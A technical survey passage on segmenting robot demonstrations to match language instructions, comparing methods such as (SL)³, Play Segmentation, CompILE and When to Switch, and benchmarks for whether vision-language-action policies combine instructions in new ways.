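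For the first step, let $S_{i,j}$ be the highest log-probability of dividing the first $i$ actions among the first $j$ sentences. The last segment must begin after some earlier action $k$, so

$$S_{i,j}=\max_{k<i}\Big[S_{k,j-1}+\log\pi(a_{k+1:i}\mid o_{k+1:i},l_j)\Big],$$

where $o$ stands for the observations. The algorithm tries every possible start because the executor's prediction depends on all the actions since the segment began. The computation therefore grows with the square of the recording's length, whereas TACO's grows in proportion to it.

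The objective also includes a stop after every segment, even the last. TACO's published recursion has no factor for a final stop, so it would provide no example of when to finish a subtask that only ever comes last, such as putting the block in the drawer.

The cycle needs a reasonable first segmentation, and Sharma and colleagues found that an untrained executor gives extremely poor ones. They therefore fit a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that switch between unobserved states, to the actions alone. The model has three states, and every change of state becomes a boundary. This initial segmentation was 87.9% accurate compared with the true one.

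Such a good start may be largely due to the data. In ALFRED, the household simulator used in these tests and in the SPRINT experiments, an agent has just 12 kinds of action. Movement makes up about 80% of each recording, and handling objects requires different actions, so a change of subtask is often visible in the action names. With a robot arm's continuous motor commands, reaching for a drawer and reaching for a block would look much more alike.

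### Results with a tenth of the annotations

Sharma and colleagues trained (SL)³ on 2,000 demonstrations with subtask sentences and 19,000 with only goals. With 10% of the demonstrations annotated, it completed about as many subtasks as the fully annotated version, which completed 53%. A policy that went straight from goal to actions completed 25%, and one that generated all the subtask sentences first, without dividing the actions into segments, completed 39%.

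Whole tasks were much harder. The version with 10% annotation completed none on its own. It completed 16.1% with a navigation module from HLSM, an earlier ALFRED agent that itself completed 17.2%, and 40.4% with a planner that had the true map. Navigation was the main obstacle, partly because the demonstrations go straight to the right place and so don't show how to search a room. Even the fully annotated version succeeded in only 15% of navigation subtasks.

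An offline test measured how often the predicted actions for a subtask exactly matched the demonstration, ignoring which object the agent selected:

| Training | Subtasks predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| 10% annotated | 56% |
| All annotated | 58% |
| True segment boundaries supplied | 65% |
| 10% annotated, no pretraining on text | 49% |
| 10% annotated, policies updated only on annotated demonstrations | 52% |

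In this dataset, knowing when each instruction applied helped more than having more instructions. Supplying the true boundaries added at least seven points, while annotating ten times as many demonstrations added two. (SL)³'s own boundaries were therefore still lowering its performance by a fair amount.

Segmentation seems to help mainly with long recordings. When Sharma and colleagues replaced each stretch of navigation with a single teleport action, the average recording shrank from 50 actions to 9. (SL)³ then did no better than the method that never segments (55.6% against 56.7%), and the direct policy scored nearly as well (53.6%).

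Sharma and colleagues also tried goals with new combinations of subtasks. In the training data, the agent heats an apple only after slicing it. Given the goal "slice a heated apple", the controller generated a plan that put heating first. It also produced a sensible plan for "clean and cool an apple". But it skipped steps when a goal listed four operations in a row, and it generated a plan to slice a bowl when given that goal.

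These examples are encouraging for planning but provide little evidence about control, because Sharma and colleagues inspected the controller's sentences without measuring whether the executor could carry them out. They note that executing plans with unfamiliar objects or actions would need more work. Slicing a heated apple also involves familiar subtasks in a new order, so it does not test recombination within an instruction.

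### Finding the parts of a written instruction

A teacher may write instructions as a paragraph instead of a list. *Finding Sub-task Structure with Natural Language Instruction* (Ri, Hou and colleagues, 2022) applies CTC to this case with an algorithm called A2LCTC. Simple rules split the text into verb phrases, and a network estimates which phrase each action belongs to. Training sums over all segmentations that keep the phrases in order. After training, a dynamic program picks the best segmentation.

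On ALFRED recordings from familiar rooms, the best of ten training runs found 61.2% of the subgoal segments exactly, compared with 8.8% for dividing the actions equally among the phrases. But the average over the ten runs was 41.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.2. When Ri and colleagues trained on recordings of all lengths from the start, instead of beginning with short ones, the average fell to 14.6%. They attribute the drop to the huge number of poor segmentations that long recordings allow, which together take up much of the probability early in training.

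The segments improved an agent's performance modestly. Ri and colleagues used them to train the agent to track its progress through the instructions, and measured how often it predicted all of a subgoal's actions correctly, given the expert's actions up to that point. In unfamiliar rooms, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 41.4%. Segments made by equal division raised it to 38.8%, so most of the gain came from tracking progress in small steps, even inaccurate ones. The success rate on complete tasks did not change significantly, staying below 3% in familiar rooms and at zero in unfamiliar ones.

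As with MIL-NCE, a text encoder that ignores word order worked best. A2LCTC averages the word vectors of each phrase. With an encoder that processes the words in sequence, it found only 18.9% of segments exactly in familiar rooms, apparently because the training signal was too weak for a more complex encoder.

### Summing or committing to the best segmentation

TACO and A2LCTC sum over segmentations during training, while (SL)³ commits to the best one before each update. The values of the two objectives can't differ by much. If $N$ segmentations are possible and the best has likelihood $p_{\max}$, then

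$$\log p_{\max}\;\le\;\log\sum_{\zeta\in Z}p(\zeta)\;\le\;\log p_{\max}+\log N,$$

where $p(\zeta)$ is the likelihood of one segmentation. For 64 steps and five labels, $\log N$ is about 13.3, or 0.21 per step. Late in training, when one segmentation has nearly all the probability, the objectives almost coincide.

Summing over all segmentations and committing to the best one differ most at the start of training. When the policies are untrained, the sum gives the six clips the graded weights in the left half of the earlier table, but all ten segmentations score equally, so the choice of a best one is arbitrary. Committing therefore requires a separate start-up procedure. It can also make an early mistake permanent, through the same feedback that causes early collapse in TACO.

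Summing over alignments has its own difficulties, which TACO addresses with dropout and A2LCTC by starting training on short recordings. It also takes more computation, because each update must evaluate every subtask in the sketch at every step of a recording. Five instructions therefore require roughly five times as many predictions as ordinary cloning. After committing to one alignment, training can draw individual steps at random and treat them as ordinary labelled data.

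For a small policy, summing over segmentations and gradually moving towards one seems safer, if the recordings are short or training starts with short ones. Committing to one segmentation from the start is more practical for a large policy, or when there is a good first segmentation. No experiment here compares the two on the same task with everything else equal, so this is a judgement based on how the methods work.

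### Recent work aligns first

Work from 2026 has mostly gone back to finding boundaries before training the policy. *Cortex* (2026) is the closest to the earlier methods because it also starts from an ordered list of subtasks without times. It represents each subtask by a typical range of robot states, actions and image features, then uses dynamic programming to find the boundaries $t_1<\dots<t_{K-1}$ that minimise

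$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[E_k+\lambda_d\left(\frac{t_k-t_{k-1}}{T}-\rho_k\right)^2\right]+\lambda_m\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}m(t_k),$$

where $t_0=0$ and $t_K=T$. Here $E_k$ is the average mismatch between subtask $k$ and the frames in its segment, $\rho_k$ is the share of the recording it should take up, and $m(t_k)$ is the amount of motion at the boundary. The constants $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ set the importance of duration and motion. A vision-language model supplies rough boundaries for a few reference recordings, which solves the start-up problem. In the six-clip example, the motion term would favour a boundary in the idle clip, but a neighbour would still have to absorb the pause.

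The researchers fine-tuned a policy on about 10 hours of data segmented this way and combined it with a model that chooses the next subtask. Over 20 trials of each task, the system completed a chemistry procedure 65% of the time and a washing task 55%. Two policies that received only the overall instruction never completed either task. When a person chose the subtasks for the same fine-tuned policy, the success rates rose to 75% and 70%.

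These results show that automatic boundaries can be good enough for long tasks on a real robot, but they leave unclear how much the boundaries matter, because the unsuccessful policies also lacked the model that chooses subtasks. *Cortex* doesn't compare its segmentation with joint training or hand-marked boundaries.

Other systems rely more heavily on vision-language models. *PDRVLA* (2026) uses one to predict subtask descriptions and their boundaries wherever a dataset lacks them, as part of annotating about 1.88 million robot recordings. *Keypose Exploration* (2026) uses the robot's trajectory to correct a vision-language model's proposals. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) splits recordings at the points where the gripper grasps or releases something, then has a model label each segment several times and takes the majority answer. Hoepner and colleagues instead learn the boundaries from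 labelled windows.

*SURE* (2026) includes a soft-DTW alignment loss in policy training so that a policy can learn from demonstrations of the same task at different speeds, but it doesn't align the demonstrations with language. No current robot model seems to directly follow TACO in combining unknown instruction times with a jointly trained policy.

The computation required is probably one reason. Another is that many current policies generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a movement over several steps. These methods don't readily provide the probability of a recorded action, which TACO's recursion requires for every subtask at every timestep. A vision-language model can propose boundaries without these probabilities, but its mistakes become fixed labels unless a later stage corrects them.

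## Predicting segment boundaries and softening them

If a small share of the behaviour has accurately timed labels, a model can learn from them what the start and end of an instruction look like, then predict boundaries in the rest. This approach needs no task sketch and no jointly trained policy. Hoepner and colleagues applied it, in a method they call Play Segmentation, to long recordings in which an agent does one thing after another and only a few windows have labels.

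### Learning to recognise a complete instruction

Play Segmentation trains two models that share most of their parameters. One names the instruction in a window, and the other estimates the probability that the window contains exactly one complete instruction. The second model also needs examples of bad windows. Since the labelled windows are all good ones, Hoepner and colleagues create bad ones by altering them at random:

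- They move the end earlier or later.
- They move the start earlier.
- They stretch the window at both ends.
- They shift the whole window earlier or later.

Mistimed windows thus become training data. To segment a new recording, let $p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that an instruction starting at step $i$ ends at step $j$. A segment from $i$ to $j$ then has the score

$$\log p_{ij}+\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\log(1-p_{it}),$$

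which is high if the instruction probably ends at $j$ and probably hasn't ended before. In the six-clip example, suppose the end probabilities for an instruction that starts at clip 1 are 0.1 at clip 1, 0.7 at clip 2 and 0.2 at clip 3. A first segment of two clips has a probability of $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, while one that also includes the idle clip has $0.9\times0.3\times0.2\approx0.05$. Dynamic programming finds the division of the recording with the highest total score.

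The number of operations in this search grows with the cube of the recording's length. The published algorithm finds the best score separately for every possible number of segments, which looks unnecessary because that number is free to vary. Keeping one best score per step would give the same answer, and the number of operations would grow only with the square. However, the network must still score the candidate windows, and CALVIN's longest recording, with 30,838 steps, contains about 475 million of them. Hoepner and colleagues therefore limit segments in CALVIN to between 20 and 100 steps and process each recording in sections. If the last segment of a section looks unfinished, the next section starts where that segment began.

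Play Segmentation needs its few labelled windows to be accurate. Suppose the label "open the drawer" is one clip late and covers clips 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Shifting this window one clip earlier gives the correct window, but training treats it as a bad example. The method can extend well-timed labels to more data, but it can't correct labels that are always late.

### True, predicted and random windows

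Hoepner and colleagues started with 10% of the labelled windows in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN. They added new windows until the dataset had as many as the full labelled set, then trained a policy by imitation. The new windows came from four sources:

- Play Segmentation.
- Two video models, UnLoc and TriDet, which the team adapted to crop one instruction out of a larger random window.
- Random cuts, with lengths between those of the shortest and longest labelled windows.
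- The remaining labelled windows, with their true boundaries but without their labels.

A video classifier trained on the starting set labelled both the random windows and the true ones. It was about 92% accurate on held-out labelled windows in BabyAI and 95% in CALVIN. The table uses each benchmark's usual score, with a limit of 25 steps per BabyAI task.

| Training data | BabyAI | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
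| All labels | 0.907 | 1.698 |
| Starting set and relabelled true windows | 0.843 | 1.679 |
| 50% of the labels | 0.805 | 1.411 |
| Starting set and Play Segmentation | 0.702 | 1.477 |
| 25% of the labels | 0.645 | 1.230 (starting set) |
| Starting set and UnLoc | 0.583 | 1.315 |
| 10% of the labels | 0.544 (starting set) | 0.867 |
| Starting set and TriDet | 0.261 | 1.394 |
| Starting set and random windows | 0.053 | 1.169 |

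The same classifier labeled the random and true windows, so the difference between 0.053 and 0.843 comes from where the windows begin and end. This is some of the most direct evidence that boundaries matter for control.

In both environments, Play Segmentation achieved slightly more than half of the improvement that true boundaries gave. Hoepner and colleagues conclude that it helped more than doubling the number of labels did. The BabyAI results support this well, since the policy trained with Play Segmentation clearly outperformed one trained on two and a half times as many labels. In CALVIN, its margin over doubled labels was 0.07, but each score varied by about 0.09 between runs, so the two methods may be equally good.

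In BabyAI, 83% of the predicted boundaries were correct, but the method found only 63% of the true ones, and every missed boundary merges two tasks into one window. Only 52% of the new windows had the recorded label. The share with a correct label is somewhat higher, because an agent on its way to one object sometimes reaches another, which makes a second label correct too.

The mixture formula for cloning explains why such labels helped at all. If the original 10% of windows were all labeled correctly and 52% of the others were, about 56% of all windows had the right label, which is enough to keep the right action the most probable one.

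In CALVIN, the remaining gap may exist because Play Segmentation extracted many windows for some tasks and few for others. The policy tended to improve most on the tasks that gained the most windows.

### Why random windows did more harm in BabyAI

Random windows lowered the BabyAI score by 90% but had little effect in CALVIN. Hoepner and colleagues attribute this to the length of the instructions. CALVIN's labelled windows last 32 to 64 steps, so a random window of similar length usually contains at most one instruction and some extra frames. BabyAI's tasks vary much more. Recordings of ten consecutive tasks took 11 to 71 steps, an average of about one to seven steps per task, while some labelled windows were much longer. A random window of 13 steps would often span two or more tasks. The classifier has never processed such a window but must still choose one of the known instructions.

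Other differences between the experiments probably contributed too. Nine out of ten windows in the BabyAI dataset were new, compared with three out of four in CALVIN. Training samples individual steps, so long windows have more influence than short ones, and in BabyAI the long random windows are the most likely to span several tasks. This also explains why UnLoc, whose windows were very short, made little difference in BabyAI. The CALVIN policy depended less on the labels because it also learned from goal images, as in Lynch and Sermanet's method.

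Varied wrong labels protect a policy only if the wrong actions also vary. BabyAI's agent has four actions in this test, so many different tasks require the same action at a given state. If the classifier's labels for random windows were no better than chance, only about 15% of all windows would have the right label, and the policy would usually choose the most common action regardless of the instruction.

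This BabyAI test does not measure performance on new combinations of colour and object type. Every instruction is to go to an object, which has one of six colours and one of three types, and the classifier can only choose from instructions it trained on. Holding some combinations out of training would make it a test of recombination, but the classifier would also need a way to produce the missing combinations.

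### Boundaries as probabilities

Play Segmentation chooses one boundary and discards the alternatives, whereas a soft boundary gives each of several candidates a probability. This makes it possible to learn boundaries by gradient descent, because a hard boundary moves only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient.

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CompILE*, used soft boundaries to segment trajectories without any labels. Their model divides a trajectory into a chosen number of segments and summarises each one as a code, and a policy then has to reproduce the recorded actions from the codes. A network predicts a probability distribution over the end of each segment. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that segment $i$ has ended by step $t$, then step $t$ belongs to segment $i$ with weight

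$$m_i(t)=\big[1-F_i(t)\big]\prod_{j<i}F_j(t).$$

The first factor requires that segment $i$ is still going on, and the product requires that all earlier segments have ended. For the last segment, $F_i(t)$ is 0 for all $t$.

Suppose the model is unsure whether the idle clip in the six-clip example belongs to the first or the second segment, and is 80% sure that the third segment starts at clip 6 and not at clip 5. The weights are then:

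| Clip | First segment | Second segment | Third segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (idle) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each segment's cloning loss counts every step by its weight,

$$L_i=-\sum_t m_i(t)\,\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the segment's code. If the policy predicts the action in clip 5 better from the second code than from the third, the gradient moves the boundary later. TACO trains its policies with weights of the same form, but derives them from the policies' own predictions and a list of subtasks.

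This kind of training can produce two degenerate solutions, in which the model either puts everything into one segment or shrinks segments to single steps. Kipf and colleagues discourage both by assuming in advance that segment lengths vary around a typical value. After training, they replace the soft boundaries with hard ones.

In one test, a simulated two-link arm touched coloured targets in a given order. The model trained on recordings with three targets and was tested on recordings with three or five. The table gives the percentage accuracy in recovering the exact boundaries. The model always received the number of segments as input.

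| Extra information during training | Three targets | Five targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 41.7 |
| The task in each segment | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| The boundaries | 99.8 | 98.8 |

A task sketch was therefore almost as useful as the boundaries. This is encouraging for anyone whose labels are in the right order but badly timed, though touching a target is a much clearer event than most things a teacher would describe.

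Without a sketch, many of the errors were large. Counting boundaries that were one step off as correct only raised the F1 score for three targets from 74.3% to 78.9%. In a grid world, the instructions named types of object, such as a tree, but the codes mostly represented locations. A policy trained on these codes can repeat them in new sequences, but would still need a way to connect them to words.

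### Softening a detected transition

Soft boundaries have a different use in recent work on vision-language-action models. These models often produce a chunk of future actions at once, so the robot doesn't have to wait for each new prediction. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, found that the errors in long chunks are concentrated where the robot switches from one movement to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. They trained the model to predict these transitions and use the prediction when generating actions.

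The transition labels come from the robot's actions, not from language. An algorithm called PELT looks for points where the pattern of movement changes, with a penalty for each additional point. Since a real transition takes several steps and PELT may be slightly off, Yu and colleagues turn each detected point into a soft label,

$$p=e^{-d^2/2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the detected point in steps. The label is 1 at that point, 0.61 one step away, 0.14 two steps away and 0.01 three steps away. Beyond that it is 0, so each transition affects seven steps.

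The model's own predictions are unreliable early in training, so the part that generates actions receives the soft labels instead. Half the time, Yu and colleagues shift these labels by one step at random. This jitter is meant to prepare the policy for the imperfect predictions it will get at test time.

They compared the choices on VLABench, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, with 20 actions per chunk. To measure label accuracy, they recorded when the benchmark's scripted demonstrator switched between movements. A label counted as correct if it was within three steps, or 0.3 seconds, of a recorded switch.

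| Source of the transition labels | Labels that were correct | Real switches found | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transition labels | – | – | 28.1% |
| Random steps | 30% | 28% | 28.5% |
| Moments of lowest speed | 40% | 21% | 31.2% |
| PELT, hard labels | 82% | 70% | 32.3% |
| PELT, soft labels without jitter | 82% | 70% | 32.8% |
| PELT, soft labels with jitter | 82% | 70% | 33.0% |

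The policy scored 0.7 points higher with softened labels than with hard ones. Each score comes from 2,500 test episodes, so its standard error is up to about 0.9 points, and the full method's success also varied by about 0.5 points between training runs. Softening may have helped a little, but this experiment can't establish that it did. Hard labels alone produced most of the improvement over a policy without transition labels.

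A network trained on hard labels may already learn something close to soft ones. If PELT places the boundary a step early in some recordings and a step late in others, predicting the average of these labels minimises the loss, and that average spreads the transition over several steps.

Jitter also made little difference to ordinary performance, but it protected the policy against larger timing errors. Yu and colleagues shifted the predicted transitions at test time and measured success again:

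| Shift in steps | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without jitter | 24.6% | 24.8% | 30.1% | 32.8% | 30.8% | 26.4% | 30.4% |
| Trained with jitter | 29.4% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 33.0% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 30.9% |

A shift of three steps in either direction reduced success by less than three points with jitter and by six to eight points without it. Removing the timing signal gave 31.8% success, so a policy may do better with no timing information than with slightly wrong information, although some of these differences are small.

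The method also improved the timing of the robot's movements. In new demonstrations, the policy opened or closed the gripper within one step of the right moment 91.5% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the same policy without transition labels. In 50 trials of one task on a real robot, success rose from 48% to 66%. This increase is promising but slightly less than two standard errors.

Better timing barely helped on test tasks that phrase the instruction differently. The policy with transition labels succeeded 21.0% of the time, and the one without them 20.8%. Yu and colleagues had frozen the part of the model that processes images and text. When they trained that part too, success on these tasks rose to 31.0%. Performance seems to have been limited by how well the model interpreted the instruction, which timing labels derived from movements can't improve.

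A policy that fails between two subtasks has not necessarily learned from mistimed labels. The policies in these results had one instruction for the whole task, so late subtask labels could not have caused their errors at transitions. Some movements are harder to predict at the moment they change.

### What a soft boundary does to a cloned policy

Yu and colleagues softened the signal that marks when the robot switches. Softening an instruction label is riskier, because it trains the policy to perform some actions under the wrong instruction.

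Suppose an algorithm detects the switch between two instructions at some step. A hard boundary puts all the weight on that step as the switch time, while a soft one splits the weight equally among that step, the step before it and the step after it. The table shows how many steps' worth of training weight falls under the wrong instruction, and how much weight the new instruction gets at its true first step.

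| Detected switch | Wrong weight, hard | Wrong weight, soft | First step, hard | First step, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| One step late | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two steps late | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten steps late | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Softening doesn't reduce the amount of wrong training in any of these cases, and it adds some when the detected switch is correct. Its benefit appears in the second row, where the hard boundary is always one step late and the policy never trains on the start of the behaviour under the new instruction. A soft boundary includes that step, and a weight of one third can be enough for the policy to learn it. If every example of that state under the new instruction shows the right action, the policy that minimises the cloning loss chooses that action, however small the weight.

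A soft boundary therefore helps with errors smaller than its width, mainly by recovering the steps that a hard boundary would cut off. The labels in *When to Switch* extend 0.3 seconds to either side of the boundary. A teacher who speaks a second or two late would be 10 to 20 steps late at the same control rate, well outside that range.

Widening the boundary to two seconds on either side would cover such a delay, but it would also cover short behaviours entirely. If the delay is roughly constant, it makes more sense to shift the labels earlier first, then soften the boundaries only enough to cover the remaining uncertainty.

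### Automatic boundaries in recent robot systems

Robot systems from 2026 mostly use hard boundaries, which they obtain from language models, robot movements or both. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, start with demonstrations that have a single instruction for the whole task:

1. A language model splits the instruction into short subtasks, using a small set of verbs such as "move", "rotate", "open" and "close".
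2. A program divides the recording according to whether the gripper is opening, closing or doing neither. It also describes the arm's motion in words such as "move forward".
3. If there are as many subtasks as gripper segments, the program pairs them in order.
4. If not, the language model uses the list of motions to place the boundaries, with no gaps between subtasks.

Subtasks can be paired with the wrong segments even when the number of each matches. If the robot drops an object and grasps it again, the recording has extra segments, and a subtask list that happens to be too long by the same number will still pass the check. Every label after the drop could then be on the wrong segment.

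Ma and colleagues use the segments to train a policy that also predicts its progress through the current subtask and when to stop. The progress estimate only has to show that the end is near, so they round it to the nearest tenth or so. The stop signal has to be precise, so they train on the last step of each subtask eight times as often as on the other steps.

This makes the progress signal much more tolerant of a late boundary than the stop signal. If a 30-step subtask has its boundary three steps late, progress at the true end is about 0.9 instead of 1. The stop signal is on the wrong step, and the extra repetitions make that step count eight times.

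CycleVLA raised one robot policy's average success rate from 65.0% to 86.0% and another's from 65.2% to 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and the wording of instructions. These gains don't measure the quality of the boundaries, because CycleVLA also uses a vision-language model to predict failures, reverses the robot's movements when the model predicts one, and chooses among several sampled actions for the next attempt.

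Gripper changes are easy to detect and often coincide with real boundaries, which is why *Differentiate-and-Inject* also relies on them. But they miss some of the boundaries that matter most for instructions. In the six-clip example, the gripper stays closed from when it grasps the red block until it releases it in the drawer, so no gripper change marks the switch from "pick up the red block" to "put it in the drawer", where a late label does the most damage. Pushing a block may involve no gripper change at all. A method like PELT could detect the change from lifting to carrying, because the direction of movement changes, but it might also split a single instruction at every turn of the arm.

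*Cortex* also uses the order and typical duration of the subtasks, which should prevent large errors when the subtask list is right. But like TACO, it has to assign a segment to every listed subtask, even one the robot never carried out. *PDRVLA* relies on a vision-language model, which can recognise events that don't show in the gripper's state. It annotates overlapping windows, so an event cut off at the edge of one window may appear whole in the next, but the system must then reconcile any conflicting answers.

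### Wrong and missing labels

Softening and jitter help only when the right label is nearby in time. In the six-clip example, with every label one clip late, slightly softening the boundaries would change the labels of some steps at the edges of clip 6, but most of that clip would still be labeled "pick up the red block". If the teacher called the red block blue, every step in the window would have the wrong instruction, and moving or softening the boundaries would make no difference. The same is true when a vision-language model confuses opening a drawer with closing it.

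Softening a boundary doesn't help when a label is missing. If the teacher never mentions picking up the block, a soft boundary would only split that behaviour between two wrong instructions. Such steps need a way to remain unlabelled, such as a drop cost or a confidence threshold. In CALVIN, Hoepner and colleagues discarded windows when the classifier was unsure of the label. This kind of filter can remove idle periods and badly cut windows, but not windows that the classifier confidently mislabels.

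Missing boundaries did little harm in *When to Switch*. Changing PELT's penalty reduced the number of detected transitions from 5.1 to 1.8 per recording, but the success rate stayed at about 33%. In that setting, a missing transition only removes a hint about timing, whereas a missing boundary in language labels puts two behaviours under one instruction. The same detector could therefore be good enough for smoothing a robot's movements but a poor choice for labelling them.

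## Testing whether a policy has learned to combine instructions

Well-placed boundaries give each instruction cleaner examples, but a policy can learn those examples well and still fail when an instruction combines them in a new way. The usual scores often don't reveal this failure. A retrieval model can find the right clip from keywords, as MIL-NCE did with a text encoder that ignores word order. A localiser can place steps by their position in the list if every recording follows the same order. A policy can do whatever usually happens in the scene it observes.

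*VideoComp* (Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem for video retrieval. A model was fine-tuned on videos, each paired with a description of several events. After fine-tuning, it ranked the right video first for 43.2% of descriptions, up from 27.1%. But when it had to choose between the correct description and one with the same events in a different order, its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

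In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in robot control. They fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to pick up objects and place them in containers. With eight times as many demonstrations, the model's success rate on a real robot rose from 30% to 48%, but a score for how much its actions depended on the relevant evidence rose only from 0.21 to 0.25.

That score compares the policy's actions before and after an edit to its input. Some edits, such as a paraphrase, should leave the action unchanged, and $R$ measures how much it changes anyway. Others, such as naming a different object, should change the action by a known amount, and $S$ is the share of that change the policy makes. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

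$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its instructions is perfectly stable, with $R=0$, but it also has $S=0$ and scores zero.

More direct tests of combination differ in what they change:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A caption with a changed verb, object or relation | Understanding of words, without control |
| A caption with its events reordered | Understanding of order, without control |
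| Familiar instructions given one at a time | Chaining |
| Familiar tasks joined in one instruction | Chaining, including when to move on |
| Two familiar subtasks never demonstrated together | Partly chaining, partly recombination |
| A familiar verb with an object it was never used on | Recombination |

### Captions with one detail changed

*VideoCon* (Bansal, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write plausible but wrong captions. The model changed an object, action, attribute, number, spatial relation or the order of events, or added something that didn't happen. The team favoured captions that could not be confirmed from a single frame. A person who checked 500 altered captions judged 91% valid.

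The score is the probability, as a percentage, that a model rates a random correct caption above a random altered one. VideoCLIP, which trains on clips that only loosely overlap the speech, scored 53.2, and a newer generative video model scored 57.2. A model that judges frames separately, with no information about their order, scored 67.0. Tolerance of loose timing didn't give VideoCLIP a detailed understanding of sentences, though models trained in other ways also did poorly.

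Kim and colleagues focused on videos with several events. Their altered descriptions reorder the events, replace an action word, or cover a different part of the video. Before fine-tuning, their model chose correctly in 52.0%, 62.1% and 58.4% of these cases, respectively. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that Google has since replaced, scored 70.4%, 84.2% and 74.1%, and both models did worst on reordered events.

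These tests can reveal that a model confuses "open" with "close", which would be a serious problem for a policy that relies on that model. But passing them is weak evidence of recombination, because both the correct and the altered caption may use combinations that were common in training.

### Text models that behave like bags of words

Part of the difficulty may come from the text. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared 121 vision and language models to test whether they represent the same material similarly. For each video, they found the $k$ most similar videos according to a vision model and the $k$ most similar captions according to a language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

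One dataset has 180 synthetic videos with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". Each pair of colours gives four related captions, so every caption is closely related to three others. Many models reached nearly perfect alignment with $k=3$, but their alignment varied widely with $k=1$ or 2 because they ranked those three captions differently.

The language models tended to rank "A blue circle appears after a red circle" as the closest to "A red circle appears after a blue circle", which has the same words but the opposite meaning. They placed "A blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same as the original, further away. It was no closer than "A red circle appears before a blue circle", which doesn't mean the same. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order.

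They limit this finding to the shallower layers they took the features from. They also averaged the features over the whole caption, which may have hidden some information about order. The same models might distinguish "before" from "after" if asked directly, but a policy that receives only such an averaged vector would have little information to tell the two instructions apart.

Zhu and colleagues also ran tests with 512 real videos from VideoComp. Replacing each description with its reordered version lowered the alignment only slightly. The drop was largest for the vision models that were best aligned with text, so these models may represent order somewhat better.

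### Chains and held-out combinations

CALVIN tests whether a policy can follow five instructions in a row, but the evaluator decides when to give the next one. *APT* (2026) also tests the harder case, in which one prompt describes two tasks. When the instructions came one at a time, π0.5 and the paper's own policy did about equally well. When one prompt described both tasks, the new policy could carry them out without anyone dividing the prompt for it. TACO's tests on unseen sketches also require the policies to decide when to stop, but the sketch is already divided into subtasks.

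A test of recombination needs training data that includes every part of the instructions but leaves out some of the combinations. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) built two such tests in simulation in *Same Scene, Different Task*. In the simpler one, a robot picks up one of four coloured cubes and places it on one of four coloured plates. Training covers only the four combinations in which the cube and plate have the same colour, and testing covers the other twelve. The harder one adds a button press and uses two colours for each object, and training covers two of the eight combinations.

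Fine-tuning the whole model gave success rates of 97.7% to 100% on the demonstrated combinations. The table shows success rates on the other combinations for three vision-language-action models. The rows marked "standard" show results from this fine-tuning. In the rows marked "one skill at a time", the policy trained on separate segments and received each part of the task as its own instruction.

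| Task and training | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, standard | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Pick and place, one skill at a time | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Pick, place and press, standard | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Pick, place and press, one skill at a time | 5.8% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Changing less of the model helped in a few cases. When training changed the vision-language part only through a small set of added weights, π0.5 reached 46.3% on pick and place, but π0 reached 1.0% and GR00T 2.6%.

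Splitting the instruction turned the problem into chaining, but the policies usually failed. In training, a yellow cube in the gripper always went to the yellow plate, so the policy could probably predict the destination from the image even when its instruction named another plate.

This benchmark doesn't test new pairs of verbs and objects, because the robot has already picked up every cube and used every plate. A stricter test would check for a failure that Liu and colleagues call noun lock-in. A policy that has pushed other objects, but has only picked the bowl up, may grasp the bowl when asked to push it.

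*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tests combinations of objects and places. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two at test time. The success rate of SmolVLA, another vision-language-action model, fell from 44% in the familiar regions to 0% in the new ones. The model always reached the instructed object in the familiar regions, but not reliably in the new ones.

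A policy can score poorly on a new combination of instructions even if it understood the words. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) divides the drop in performance among three changes: how often each instruction part occurs, how the parts combine, and which situations and actions result. A robot asked to push the blue block might understand the request but fail because it has to reach into a corner where it has never pushed anything. A good test therefore keeps the required movements familiar when it changes the combination of words.

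### When the scene gives the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, without language instructions, and compared it with the same model trained with them.

| LIBERO suite | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

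In the first three suites, each scene belongs to a single task, so the policy can infer the task from the image. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene allows several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. That suite has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by always attempting the same one.

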